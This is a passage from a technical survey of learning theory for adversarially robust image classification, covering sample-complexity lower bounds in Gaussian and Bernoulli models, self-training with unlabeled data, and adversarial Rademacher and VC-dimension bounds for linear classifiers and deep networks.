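Capacity does not distinguish the two tasks. The class of halfspaces contains a robust classifier for this distribution, and the VC dimension of its robust loss class under these attacks is still at most p + 1. The class-wide guarantees therefore require a sample of order p/α² for both tasks. On the Gaussian model, ordinary learning needs far fewer examples than this worst-case figure, and robust learning needs a number between the two. The distribution-free bounds of 2026 show that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constants. They are compatible with the Gaussian result because they compare worst cases over all distributions.

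A learner also cannot avoid needing more examples by choosing a larger or smaller class, since the lower bound applies to any function from samples to classifiers. A class chosen with knowledge of θ would help, but the theorem excludes such knowledge by averaging over θ. Schmidt and colleagues point to this assumption when they discuss real images, since an algorithm might work well for the values of θ that resemble natural images and badly for most others. Convolutional networks already build in some knowledge of images, and the noise in real images may be smaller than in the model. A shortage of data is therefore a possible cause of the gap on CIFAR-10, but the theorem does not show how much of the gap is due to it.

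### A binary model in which thresholding removes the cost

The small robust gap on MNIST was hard to explain with this account. Because MNIST images are nearly black and white, Schmidt and colleagues introduced a second model with binary inputs. In this Bernoulli model, θ is a vector of +1s and −1s. Each coordinate of x equals the corresponding coordinate of yθ with probability 1/2 + τ and has the opposite sign otherwise.

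One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy if τ is at least a constant times p^(−1/4). For p = 3,072 and an error of 1%, the bound requires a τ of about 0.165, which means each coordinate agrees with its class about two thirds of the time.

Linear classifiers again need many more examples to learn robustly, on the order of ε²p/ln p to bring robust error below a value near 1/2. They can resist only much smaller attacks here than in the Gaussian case. Above ε = 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data it is trained on. At the relevant scale, with ε close to p^(−1/4), the requirement is again of order √p/ln p.

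Thresholding the input before applying the linear rule removes the need for extra examples. The classifier sets every non-negative coordinate to +1 and every negative one to −1. The original coordinates are all +1 or −1, so an attacker who moves each by less than 1 cannot change their signs, and thresholding restores the original input. The robust error then equals the ordinary error, and one example is enough for any ε below 1.

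The Bernoulli and Gaussian models behave alike in ordinary learning but differ sharply under attack. In the Bernoulli model, linear classifiers need extra examples to learn robustly, but classifiers that first threshold the input do not. Thresholding would not undo the attack in the Gaussian model, because shifted Gaussian inputs still look like ordinary ones.

### Experiments with training sets of different sizes

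Schmidt and colleagues then trained convolutional networks on class-balanced subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with each larger subset containing the smaller ones. They trained with PGD at several values of ε and tested every network against a twenty-step PGD attack. For each training-set size and attack strength, they reported the best test accuracy among all networks and training settings.

On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took significantly more images than reaching the same ordinary accuracy. SVHN shows this most clearly because its more than 600,000 training images were enough for accuracy to level off. Ordinary accuracy reached its maximum with far fewer images than robust accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was still low with the full training set, so the experiment did not reach the point where it would level off. These results are for particular networks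 trained with PGD, and unlike the Gaussian theorem, they do not rule out that another method could learn from fewer images.

The thresholding experiment tests the Bernoulli model more directly by replacing the first layer of the MNIST network with two fixed filters, one that responds to pixels brighter than ε and another that responds to pixels brighter than 1 − ε. The filters let the networks reach good robust accuracy from significantly fewer images. Against attacks of ε = 0.1, they gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, with no other change to the architecture or training. The same filters made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are not close to binary.

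The original network could have learned these filters itself, so fixing them only reduced its capacity. The improvement more likely came from the match between the filters and the data than from the smaller capacity, since a similar restriction brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.

### Unlabeled data in place of labels

Three papers from 2019 showed that most of the examples required by the Gaussian lower bound don't need labels. The two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin along the direction of θ, so a learner can estimate that direction from unlabeled inputs and needs labels only to identify which cloud is positive.

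Zhai and colleagues base a method directly on this observation. They find the unit vector v along which the unlabeled inputs are most spread out, by maximizing Σ⟨v, xᵢ⟩². The noise is equally large in all directions, so with enough inputs v points nearly along θ or −θ. A single labeled example is then enough to determine which.

Self-training instead guesses labels for the unlabeled inputs. In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) fit the averaging classifier to one labeled example, use it to guess labels for the unlabeled inputs, and then average those inputs multiplied by their guessed labels. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) analyse the same procedure with more noise, σ² = √(n₀p), so that ordinary learning takes n₀ labeled examples rather than one.

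Self-training works even when many of the guessed labels are wrong. Suppose two thirds of them are right. Each correct label contributes θ to the average and each wrong one contributes −θ, so the average is θ/3 plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A linear classifier depends only on the direction of its weights, so θ/3 gives the same classifier as θ.

The table gives the sample sizes that guarantee low robust error in each analysis. Carmon and colleagues bound the expected error, and the others give bounds that hold with high probability.

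| Analysis | Method | Labeled | Unlabeled | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | averaging | order ε²√p | none | at most 1% |
| Zhai and colleagues | direction of greatest spread | 1 | order p | at most 1% |
| Uesato and colleagues | self-training | 1 | order ε²√p | at most 1% |
| Carmon and colleagues | averaging | 4ε²√(n₀p) | none | at most 0.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues | self-training | n₀ | 288ε²√(n₀p) | at most 0.1% |

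Self-training thus needs the same order of inputs as supervised learning, although the constant in Carmon and colleagues' guarantee is 72 times larger. Unlabeled inputs carry no more information than labeled ones, because a learner can always ignore labels. The lower bound therefore still holds, and the total number of inputs must exceed the order of ε²√p/ln p.

Self-training also needs more unlabeled inputs when some of them come from the wrong distribution. Carmon and colleagues consider a mixture in which some inputs are noise unrelated to either class. If only half the inputs are relevant, self-training needs twice as many relevant inputs, and therefore four times as many inputs in total.

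Experiments on images support the argument that the extra examples don't need labels. Uesato and colleagues kept the labels of 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and removed them from another 32,000. Robust accuracy was 32.5% with the labeled images alone, 54.1% with the unlabeled images added, and 55.5% when the added images kept their labels. On SVHN, with 1,000 labels, the accuracies were 66.0%, 84.4% and 86.2%. Uesato and colleagues report that unlabeled images provide over 95% of the improvement that labeled ones do, but these accuracies give about 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 unlabeled SVHN images to the 73,000 labeled ones and gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point.

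Extra unlabeled images improve robustness only if the final stage of self-training uses a robust loss. When Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabeled images to CIFAR-10 and used such a loss, the network reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack. Ordinary self-training on the same images gave 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images but 0% under attack.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, apply the Gaussian model to consistency regularization, which trains a network to give matching predictions on altered versions of an image. They prove that order √p unlabeled points close the gap between ordinary and robust learning, using an estimator that they acknowledge is close to that of Uesato and colleagues. In practice, work on adversarial training usually avoids extra data, and consistency regularization methods use altered copies of the training images instead. The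 theorem does not cover these copies, because it assumes independent new inputs. In the Gaussian model, copies made from the sample add no information about θ, so the lower bound still applies to a learner that uses them. With real images, altered copies can help by building in knowledge of which changes leave the label intact.

### When more data costs ordinary accuracy

In all these results, more data improves robust accuracy, but it can affect the ordinary accuracy of a robustly trained model differently. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, study the cross generalization gap, which is the ordinary test loss of a robustly trained model minus that of an ordinarily trained one. Because this gap is measured on unaltered inputs, it can grow while the robust generalization gap shrinks.

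In a Gaussian model with the linear loss −y⟨w, x⟩ and a limit on the size of each weight, the effect of more data on the cross generalization gap depends on the perturbation size ε. If ε exceeds the class mean in every coordinate, the gap grows with every added example and approaches a positive limit. If ε is below the mean in every coordinate, the gap grows at first and then shrinks to zero. For means of 1, noise of 2 and ε = 0.9, the gap provably grows until at least n = 18, and this growth phase becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches 1. The Bernoulli model behaves similarly, apart from small oscillations.

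Robust learning permanently increases ordinary error when ε exceeds a coordinate's mean, because the attacker can then make the two classes coincide in that coordinate. A robust learner should ignore the coordinate, though an ordinary learner can still use it. More data reinforces these opposite choices. The shrinking difference in ordinary error on CIFAR-10 is consistent with a weaker attacker.

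In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) go further and claim that for ε slightly below the mean, the robust model's own ordinary loss falls, rises and falls again as n grows. Their proof uses a formula from the earlier paper that appears to be wrong. Let u be the average of yᵢxᵢ in one coordinate and w the model's weight on that coordinate. The robust training loss in that coordinate is −wu + ε|w|, which is lowest at w = 0 when |u| < ε. The formula instead gives w the largest allowed magnitude, with the sign opposite to u. Correcting the formula halves the cross generalization gap at every n, and the gap still rises and then falls, but the ordinary loss now falls steadily whenever ε is below the mean.

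The paper also reports simulations that do not depend on that formula. Min and colleagues simulated one-dimensional Gaussian classes with means of ±1 and noise of 1, and counted errors directly instead of using the linear loss. Ordinary error rose with n when ε was above 1, and rose before falling when ε was between 0.7 and 1.

They also construct an example in which ordinary error rises with every added example. Its data lie in N columns, each with a positive point at height m and a negative point at height −m. The classifier draws a boundary at some height in each column, by default at zero. If ε exceeds 2m, protecting a positive training point means lowering the boundary below −m, which misclassifies the negative point in the same column. Each newly seen column's ordinary error therefore rises from 0 to 1/2. Its robust error falls from 1 to 1/2, because the attacker could push both points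 across a boundary at zero. With 100 columns and 100 training examples, the learner has seen about 63 columns on average, so ordinary error has risen from zero to about 32% and robust error has fallen from 100% to about 68%.

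## Rademacher bounds for the adversarial loss, from 2018 to 2026

Adversarial Rademacher complexity bounds the robust generalization gap for every predictor in a class and for any distribution, whereas the Gaussian lower bound applies to one family of distributions. The Rademacher bound depends on the training inputs and on how large the predictors' weights may be. Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh introduced the quantity in 2018, at the same time as Yin and colleagues. Both groups found bounds for linear classifiers, but a bound for deep networks took several more years.

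The theory works with a classifier's score f(x), a real number whose sign is the predicted label. The margin y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct, and it grows as the score moves away from zero. Under attack, the relevant quantity is the worst-case margin, the lowest value of y·f(z) over all z in U(x). Let F be the class of scoring functions and F̃ the class of their worst-case margins. For any margin threshold γ fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

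R_U(f) ≤ (fraction of training examples with worst-case margin at most γ) + (2/γ) · Rad_S(F̃) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

Without an attacker, the same inequality holds with ordinary margins and Rad_S(F). The attack's effect on capacity is therefore the difference between Rad_S(F̃) and Rad_S(F). These bounds are consistent with the existence of classes of VC dimension 1 whose robust losses are arbitrarily complex, because bounding the weights also limits how sharply the score can change between nearby inputs.

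### Linear classifiers under max-norm attacks

A linear classifier has the score ⟨w, x⟩. As in the Gaussian model, an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to ε does best to move it against the sign of its weight, so the worst-case margin is

y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack lowers the margin of every example by the same amount, so the correlation of the worst-case margins with random signs σᵢ splits into two parts:

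(1/n) Σ σᵢ (yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ − ε‖w‖₁) = ⟨w, u⟩ − ε‖w‖₁ · s

Here u is the average of σᵢyᵢxᵢ and s is the average of the signs σᵢ. The expected maximum of ⟨w, u⟩ over the class is the ordinary Rademacher complexity. The second part depends on the data only through n, since s is an average of n fair signs, with typical size 1/√n.

Let the class contain all weight vectors whose q-norm is at most M. (The q-norm is the q-th root of Σ|wⱼ|^q, so the 2-norm is the usual length.) The largest 1-norm in this class is M·p^(1−1/q). Yin and colleagues proved that, for some constant c between 0 and 1,

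max( Rad_S(F), c·εM·p^(1−1/q)/√n ) ≤ Rad_S(F̃) ≤ Rad_S(F) + εM·p^(1−1/q)/√n.

The upper bound follows from maximizing the two parts separately. The lower bound comes from pairing each choice of signs with its opposite. Reversing all signs and replacing w by −w leaves ⟨w, u⟩ unchanged but turns the penalty ε‖w‖₁·s into a bonus of the same size. The average of the two maxima is therefore at least the maximum of ⟨w, u⟩ alone, so an attack never lowers the complexity. The average is also at least half the bonus for a weight vector with the largest 1-norm, because w = 0 is available when the term is a penalty. The upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor.

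When the class limits the 2-norm of the weights to M, the added term is εM√p/√n. The factor √p comes from weight vectors whose p entries all have size M/√p. Such a vector has 2-norm M but 1-norm M√p, and the attacker can exploit every coordinate. If the class instead limits the 1-norm to M, the attacker can lower the margin by at most εM, whatever the dimension p, and the factor √p disappears.

However, a 1-norm limit excludes most evenly spread vectors unless M grows like √p, so it suits problems in which a good classifier can rely on a few coordinates. In the Gaussian model, every coordinate carries a little evidence, so a 1-norm limit tight enough to remove the factor would also exclude the best classifier. Yin and colleagues report that, in their experiments on handwritten digits, a 1-norm penalty narrowed the robust gap and the gap grew with the input dimension.

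### Other attack norms

Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, extended the result to attackers who may move the input by up to ε in any r-norm. The worst-case margin becomes y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_{r*}, where r* is the dual exponent, defined by 1/r + 1/r* = 1. The added term is then at most

(εM / 2√n) · max( p^(1 − 1/r − 1/q), 1 ),

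and the lower bound has the same form with 2√2 in place of 2. The dimension has no effect when 1/r + 1/q is at least 1. The table gives the factor contributed by the dimension in nine cases.

| Attack limited in | Weights limited in 1-norm | Weights limited in 2-norm | Weights limited in max-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| max-norm | 1 | √p | p |
| 2-norm | 1 | 1 | √p |
| 1-norm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Awasthi and colleagues conclude that someone training a linear classifier against r-norm attacks should penalize a q-norm of the weights with q no larger than r*, because for any larger q the lower bound has a term that grows with dimension. The usual 2-norm penalty therefore suits 2-norm attacks but not max-norm attacks.

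### The added term for a CIFAR-10 image

Despite its factor of √p, the added term is small for CIFAR-10. Each image has p = 3,072 colour values, so √p is about 55. On a scale from 0 to 1, the usual attack has ε = 8/255, so ε√p is about 1.7. An image whose colour values have a root-mean-square of 0.5 has a length of about 28. With n = 50,000 such training images and weights of length at most 1, the ordinary complexity is at most 28/√n, or about 0.124. The added term is at most 1.7/√n, or about 0.008, which is 6% of the ordinary one. The sharper constant of Awasthi and colleagues halves this to 3%.

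The share stays small because the length of the image also grows like √p. The ratio of the two terms is ε divided by the root-mean-square colour value, so it doesn't depend on the dimension, and a larger image with similar colour values would have the same ratio. Preprocessing matters more than image size. If subtracting the average colour reduces the root-mean-square value to 0.25, the share rises to about 13%.

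A 6% increase in complexity cannot explain the early CIFAR-10 experiments, where the robust gap was roughly ten times the ordinary one. Attacks also leave the VC dimension of halfspaces unchanged, so by either measure the capacity of a linear class is almost the same with and without an attacker.

The margins can change far more. If the weights are evenly spread with length 1 and almost all training images have an ordinary margin of at least 2, the complexity term in the ordinary bound is 2 × 0.124 / 2, or about 0.12. The attack lowers each margin by 1.74, which reduces the 2 to 0.26. The term then becomes 2 × 0.132 / 0.26, or about 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything about the error rate. Almost all of this eightfold increase comes from the smaller margins.

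### Why layer-by-layer proofs fail under attack

A network with l layers computes f(x) = W_l ρ(W_(l−1) ρ( … ρ(W_1 x) … )), where the Wⱼ are weight matrices and ρ is a fixed function applied to each unit, often the ReLU, max(0, t). Yin and colleagues showed that under max-norm attacks, the complexity of such networks is at least of order r(B + ε√p)/√n when the product of the layers' spectral norms is limited to r. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. They contrasted the √p with a bound for ordinary losses by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, in which the dimension appears explicitly only in a logarithm. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, however, ε√p again adds only 6% to B.

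Upper bounds were harder to find. For ordinary losses, one standard proof removes the layers one at a time. If the norm of the last layer is at most M_l, that layer can multiply the correlation with random signs by at most M_l, and ReLU adds a factor of 2 at most. Hence

Rad_S(l layers) ≤ 2M_l · Rad_S(l − 1 layers).

Repeating the step until only a linear layer remains gives a bound of order B·2^l·M_1⋯M_l/√n. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir later reduced the factor 2^l to √l.

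The step that removes the last layer requires the same inputs on both sides, and an attack breaks this condition. Xiao and colleagues trace the failure to the worst perturbation x*, which depends on all the weights. After the proof removes the last layer, the remaining expression evaluates the smaller network at perturbations chosen against the full network. These generally differ from the perturbations chosen against the smaller network, which its adversarial complexity uses.

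A network with one hidden unit is enough to show this. Let f(x) = w·max(0, x), and take a positive example with x > ε. To reduce the score, the attacker lowers x if w = 1 and raises it if w = −1. The first layer is identical in both cases, but its input depends on a weight in the layer above.

### Surrogate losses

The two groups that introduced adversarial Rademacher complexity avoided the problem by replacing the worst-case loss with a larger surrogate loss that contains no maximum over perturbations. Khim and Loh used a "tree transform" T, which turns the network f into another function Tf through a tree-like decomposition. The ordinary loss of Tf is at least as large as the worst-case loss of f, so standard theory applied to Tf gives

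R_U(f) ≤ R(Tf) ≤ R̂(Tf) + 2L · Rad_S(T∘F) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where R and R̂ are the average losses on the population and the sample, L is the steepest slope of the loss, and T∘F is the class of transformed networks.

Yin and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Their surrogate subtracts from the ordinary margin an upper bound on how much any allowed perturbation can change the scores. One such bound is a maximum over all combinations of signs, one for each input coordinate and each hidden unit, which is infeasible to compute for a large network. A method by Raghunathan and colleagues relaxes this maximization to a semidefinite program, which gives a larger bound but can be solved in polynomial time.

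Like the penalty ε‖w‖₁ for linear classifiers, this limit depends on the weights but not on the image, so it adds a similar term, 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n), to the bound. Here b₁ limits the sum of absolute weights in the first layer, and b₂ limits a norm of the second. As in the linear case, limiting the 1-norm removes the explicit dimension factor.

A bound on a surrogate need not say much about the robust generalization gap. Subtracting the robust training error from both sides of such a bound gives

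robust gap ≤ (surrogate training loss − robust training error) + complexity and confidence terms.

The bracket is the amount by which the surrogate loss exceeds the robust error on the training set, and it need not shrink with more data. Suppose a network has a robust training error of 5% and a surrogate training loss of 60%, and the remaining terms add 10 points. The bound then limits robust risk to 70% and the robust gap to 65 points, 55 of which come from the looseness of the surrogate.

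The bound on robust risk is still valid. It can also be useful for a network trained to minimize the surrogate loss itself, as in some certified defences, because the surrogate training loss may then be low. It does not explain the robust generalization gap of a network trained with PGD, whose training objective is different.

Gao and Wang (2021) used a surrogate closer to practice, the loss under the single-step FGSM attack. This loss never exceeds the worst-case loss, so an upper bound on it does not limit robust risk. As Xiao and colleagues point out, the proof also assumes that the size of the loss gradient is at least some κ > 0 everywhere, and the bound grows without limit as κ approaches zero.

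Awasthi and colleagues bounded the worst-case loss directly, but only for networks with one hidden layer. For h₁ hidden units and norm limits M₁ and M₂ on the two layers, their general bound is of order (B + ε)·√(h₁p·ln n)·M₁M₂/√n. They also gave a finer bound for ReLU networks that depends on the number of patterns of active hidden units an attacker can produce on the sample.

### A bound for deep networks

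Xiao and colleagues gave the first bound on the worst-case loss for networks of any depth. The journal version appeared in June 2026, but the result dates from 2022, so some later work improves on it. The proof uses covers. A cover of a class at scale ζ is a finite set of functions such that every function in the class is within ζ of one of them on the sample. Dudley's integral converts the sizes of the covers at all scales into a bound on the Rademacher complexity, and smaller covers give a smaller bound.

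To build a cover of worst-case losses, one has to show that two networks with similar weights have similar worst-case losses, even though the attacker may use a different perturbation against each. Xiao and colleagues observed that a single perturbation is enough for the comparison. Suppose that on some image, network A has a worst-case loss of 0.9, reached at the perturbed image z, and network B has a worst-case loss of 0.6. B's loss at z is at most 0.6, so the two networks' losses at z differ by at least 0.3. In general, the difference between two worst-case losses is at most the difference between the ordinary losses at some point of U(x). The paper calls this point an intermediate adversarial example, and the argument doesn't require finding it.

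In one dimension, a cover of the functions wx with |w| ≤ M on a single input of size B needs about MB/ζ values of w when there is no attacker. With an attacker, the intermediate example has size at most B + ε, so M(B + ε)/ζ values are enough. For M = 1, B = 1, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.05, the number rises from 20 to 22.

The remaining difficulty for deep networks is that the intermediate example depends on which two networks are being compared. Xiao and colleagues therefore cover the weight matrices instead of the layers' outputs on fixed inputs. If two networks have similar matrices at every layer, their outputs are similar on every input of bounded norm, wherever the attacker has placed it. The proof replaces one layer at a time and adds up the resulting changes in output.

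This independence from the input makes the cover much larger. A grid over all matrices of a given size has a number of points exponential in the number of weights, and the square root of the number of weights enters the bound. For attacks limited in the 2-norm, inputs of length at most B, and layers of width at most h, the result is

Rad_S(F̃) ≤ order of (B + ε) · h · √(l ln l) · M_1⋯M_l / √n,

where Mⱼ limits the Frobenius norm of layer j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For max-norm attacks, B + ε becomes √p times the sum of ε and the largest absolute input coordinate. The paper also shows that, for some activation function and dataset, the complexity is at least of order (B + ε)·M_1⋯M_l/√n. The dependence on ε, the norms and the sample size is therefore unavoidable in a bound of this type. The factor h√(l ln l) may only reflect the method of proof.

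That factor is large because the width h includes the input dimension, which makes h at least 3,072 for CIFAR-10. The bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir for ordinary losses contains the same product of Frobenius norms and the factor √l, but has no width factor.

### Closing most of the distance to the ordinary bound

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024) removed the extra width in *Bridging the Gap* by building what they call a uniform cover. This is a finite set of weight matrices that works for every input the attacker might choose and is still much smaller than a grid.

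The construction uses Maurey sparsification, a sampling argument. Suppose that the absolute weights of a matrix W sum to at most a. Then W is a weighted average of the zero matrix and matrices whose only nonzero entry is a or −a. Averaging k of these matrices, drawn at random, gives an approximation whose Frobenius distance from W is typically at most a/√k. Its error on any input of length b is then at most ab/√k, so the approximation also works for attacked inputs.

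For h × h matrices, there are 2h² single-entry matrices of this kind, so there are about (2h²)^k approximations. The logarithm of this number is k·ln(2h²), which grows only logarithmically with the width h. For h = 3,072, ln(2h²) is about 17, while a grid over the same matrices has more than 9 million dimensions.

The resulting bound on the robust gap, up to logarithmic factors and a confidence term, is of order

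(B̃ / γ√n) · s_1⋯s_l · ( Σ (aⱼ/sⱼ)^(2/3) )^(3/2),

where sⱼ limits the spectral norm of layer j, aⱼ limits the sum of its absolute weights, and B̃ is the greatest length of an attacked input. Replacing B̃ by B gives the first version of the ordinary bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. For max-norm attacks, B̃ is at most B + ε√p. With the CIFAR-10 numbers, B is about 28 and B̃ about 29.5, so the attack raises the bound by 6% if weights and margins stay the same.

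*Bridging the Gap* compares the earlier direct bounds with their ordinary counterparts. The table gives the extra factor in each direct bound, where h is the network's width.

| Bound | Networks | Extra factor |
|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues, general version | one hidden layer | order √h |
| Xiao and colleagues (2026) | any depth | at least order √h |
| Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) | any depth | at least order √(lp) |
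| Xiao and colleagues (2024) | any depth | none, apart from the longer inputs |

The bound in the last row matches the first version of the ordinary bound. A second version replaces the sum of absolute weights with a smaller norm, the sum of the 2-norms of groups of weights. Its proof relies on a cover built from the actual inputs, so it does not carry over to attacked inputs. *Bridging the Gap* treats the difference as minor, but the sum of absolute weights can exceed the smaller norm by a factor of up to √p, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 input. The sum of absolute weights also depends indirectly on the width h, since it is about h times the Frobenius norm for a matrix whose weights all have similar sizes.

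Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, bounds the difference between the adversarial and the ordinary complexity without using width, depth or the diameter of the data. The intuition is that if the loss changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs, an attack of size ε raises it by at most Kε, however large the network. But this argument alone does not make the difference shrink as the sample grows. Chu acknowledges a related drawback in the accompanying generalization bound, which has a rate of order n^(−1/p) instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs in the sample and p is the number of values in each. With 50,000 images of 3,072 values each, 1/√n is about 0.004, but n^(−1/p) is about 0.996.

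### Weights, margins and what the bounds leave out

For the same network with the same margins, the best bounds on the ordinary and robust generalization gaps differ by about 6% at CIFAR-10 size. The observed gaps differ by about a factor of ten. The bounds can account for this only if robust training produces larger weights or smaller margins than ordinary training. Otherwise, the cause is something the bounds don't include.

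*Bridging the Gap* goes further and concludes that robust and ordinary generalization have nearly identical complexity. Matching lower bounds show this for linear classifiers. For deep networks, the lower bounds leave out most of the dependence on width and depth, so the true complexities could still differ by more than 6% even if the upper bounds agree.

The Gaussian model shows that a larger robust gap need not come from the weights or the training margins. The linear classifier built from a single example at CIFAR-10 size had a robust gap about 47 points larger than its ordinary gap. The weights are the same for both gaps, and the attack lowers the margin on the training example by only about 4%. The complexity term of the margin bound is 2.0 without the attack and about 2.2 with it. The 47-point difference comes from new examples, whose scores are on average about 24 times smaller than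 the training example's, so the same attack causes the classifier to misclassify about half of them. The bound depends on the training margins and the lengths of the inputs, but not on how the margins of new examples are distributed.

### Measured weight norms

Xiao and colleagues examined the weights and margins of 88 VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs. Adversarial training used twenty steps of PGD with ε = 8/255, and testing used forty. For each network they computed the product of the layers' Frobenius norms divided by the margin, taken as the 5th percentile over the training set. They measured margins on unaltered images after ordinary training and on attacked images after adversarial training. Dividing by the margin is necessary because doubling the weights of the last layer doubles the scores without changing any prediction.

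One can choose the limits Mⱼ based on the norms of the trained network, with a small correction for choosing them after seeing the data. The bound can therefore differ between two networks with the same architecture, or between two checkpoints from one training run, which is an advantage over measures that depend only on the hypothesis class. Unlike PAC-Bayes and stability bounds, it does not use information about the training procedure.

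The ratio was larger after adversarial training across the architectures tested on both datasets. Adversarially trained networks had larger norm products and smaller margins, although Xiao and colleagues judge that the margins contributed only modestly. They warn that the 50,000 images in CIFAR-100 are too few to train these networks well. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 50,000 images raised the ordinary accuracy of VGG-16 from 26% to 63%, but raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained VGG-16 only from 12% to 19%.

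For VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, they report the ordinary and robust gap after each kind of training.

| Training | Error measured | Training error | Test error | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45 |
| Ordinary | robust | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Adversarial | ordinary | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34 |
| Adversarial | robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90 |

The robust gap of the ordinarily trained network is zero only because the attack succeeds on every image. Xiao and colleagues use their bound to explain the other three gaps, attributing the rise in the ordinary gap from 10 to 26 points to larger weights, and the further rise from 26 to 59 points to the larger constant in the bound for attacked inputs.

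The explanation for the first rise is plausible. Both gaps are measured on unaltered images, so the same bound applies to both networks, and only their weights and margins differ. The measured ratios differ in the direction the explanation predicts, but this does not show that the larger weights cause the larger gap.

The second attribution is weaker. It compares two error measures on the same network with the same weights. In the 2026 bound, the constant is much larger for attacked inputs than for ordinary ones, mainly because of a width factor that *Bridging the Gap* removes. Without that factor, the constant is only about 6% larger, due to the greater length of attacked inputs, while the generalization gap more than doubles. The loss of margin under attack may explain part of the rise, but the analysis cannot show this because it uses the same ratio of norms to margin for both gaps of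 the adversarially trained network.

Xiao and colleagues also varied weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training. Adding it reduced both the product of norms and the robust gap of VGG-16 and VGG-19. As they raised the penalty from 0.001 to 0.009, the norms fell and the robust gap narrowed, reaching its lowest values between about 0.003 and 0.007, but the training error rose throughout. From 0.006, the network misclassified at least 5% of the attacked training images, which made the 5th-percentile margin negative. At 0.009, its error was 90% on both the training and test sets, no better than guessing. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from a poorer fit to the training data. This agrees with the experiments of Rice and colleagues, in which penalties on the weights worked less well than early stopping.

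Even strong weight decay did not bring the norms down to the level of ordinary training. Xiao and colleagues report a smallest weight-norm figure of 6.0 × 10¹² from these runs, about three times the 1.9 × 10¹² for ordinary training. They suggest that networks with small weights may be unable to fit the attacked training images, so adversarial training has to move toward larger weights, which generalize poorly. They have not tested this explanation on a large scale.

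These figures also show that the bounds are far larger than the gaps they describe. An error rate cannot exceed 1, but the bounds for VGG networks on CIFAR-10 exceed 10⁹, with or without an attacker. The bounds multiply the norms of all layers, so raising each norm by 6% in a 19-layer network triples the product. The measured norms can therefore support a comparison between networks, but the bounds do not predict the size of any network's gap.

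## A class of VC dimension one that no proper learner can learn robustly

Rademacher bounds control the robust generalization gap by limiting the size of a classifier's weights. Limiting the VC dimension d alone does not control the gap, because the VC dimension v of the robust loss class can be arbitrarily large even when d = 1. Cullina and colleagues constructed such classes in 2018 and call v the adversarial VC dimension of H.

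A year later, Montasser and colleagues used this difference to prove a stronger result. They constructed a class with d = 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly from any number of examples, even when some hypothesis in the class has zero robust risk. Until then, every guarantee of robust generalization they knew of relied on uniform convergence, which also justifies using RERM to choose a predictor from H.

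### Two points and four hypotheses

Suppose inputs are real numbers and an attacker can move any input by up to 1. One example is at 0 and another is at 10, both with the label +1. Their perturbation sets run from −1 to 1 and from 9 to 11, so they do not overlap.

The class has four hypotheses, one for each two-bit string. Each predicts +1 everywhere except at its private points, which no other hypothesis shares. A hypothesis has a private point near 0 if its first bit is 1, and one near 10 if its second bit is 1.

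| Bits | Private points, labeled −1 | Robust loss at 0 | Robust loss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 10.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0.4 and 10.4 | 1 | 1 |

The robust losses take all four patterns on the two examples, so the robust loss class shatters them. Without an attacker, all four hypotheses predict +1 at both 0 and 10, so they are indistinguishable on these examples.

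The class itself cannot shatter any pair of points. Shattering two points requires at least two hypotheses that label the first point −1, one for each label of the second, but at most one hypothesis in this class labels any given point −1. A single private point receives both labels, so the VC dimension d is exactly 1.

### Any number of points

For m points with disjoint perturbation sets, the class has 2^m hypotheses, one for each string of m bits. If bit i is 1, the hypothesis has a private point in U(xᵢ) that no other hypothesis uses. Each perturbation set must therefore contain 2^(m−1) private points. An interval or a ball contains infinitely many points, so m can be arbitrarily large. The argument that d = 1 still holds, and the robust losses on the m examples take all 2^m patterns, so v is at least m.

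Rademacher complexity shows the same contrast. On a sample of these m examples, all hypotheses make the same predictions, so Rad_S(H) is zero, but the complexity of the robust losses is 1/2, the largest possible value for losses of 0 and 1.

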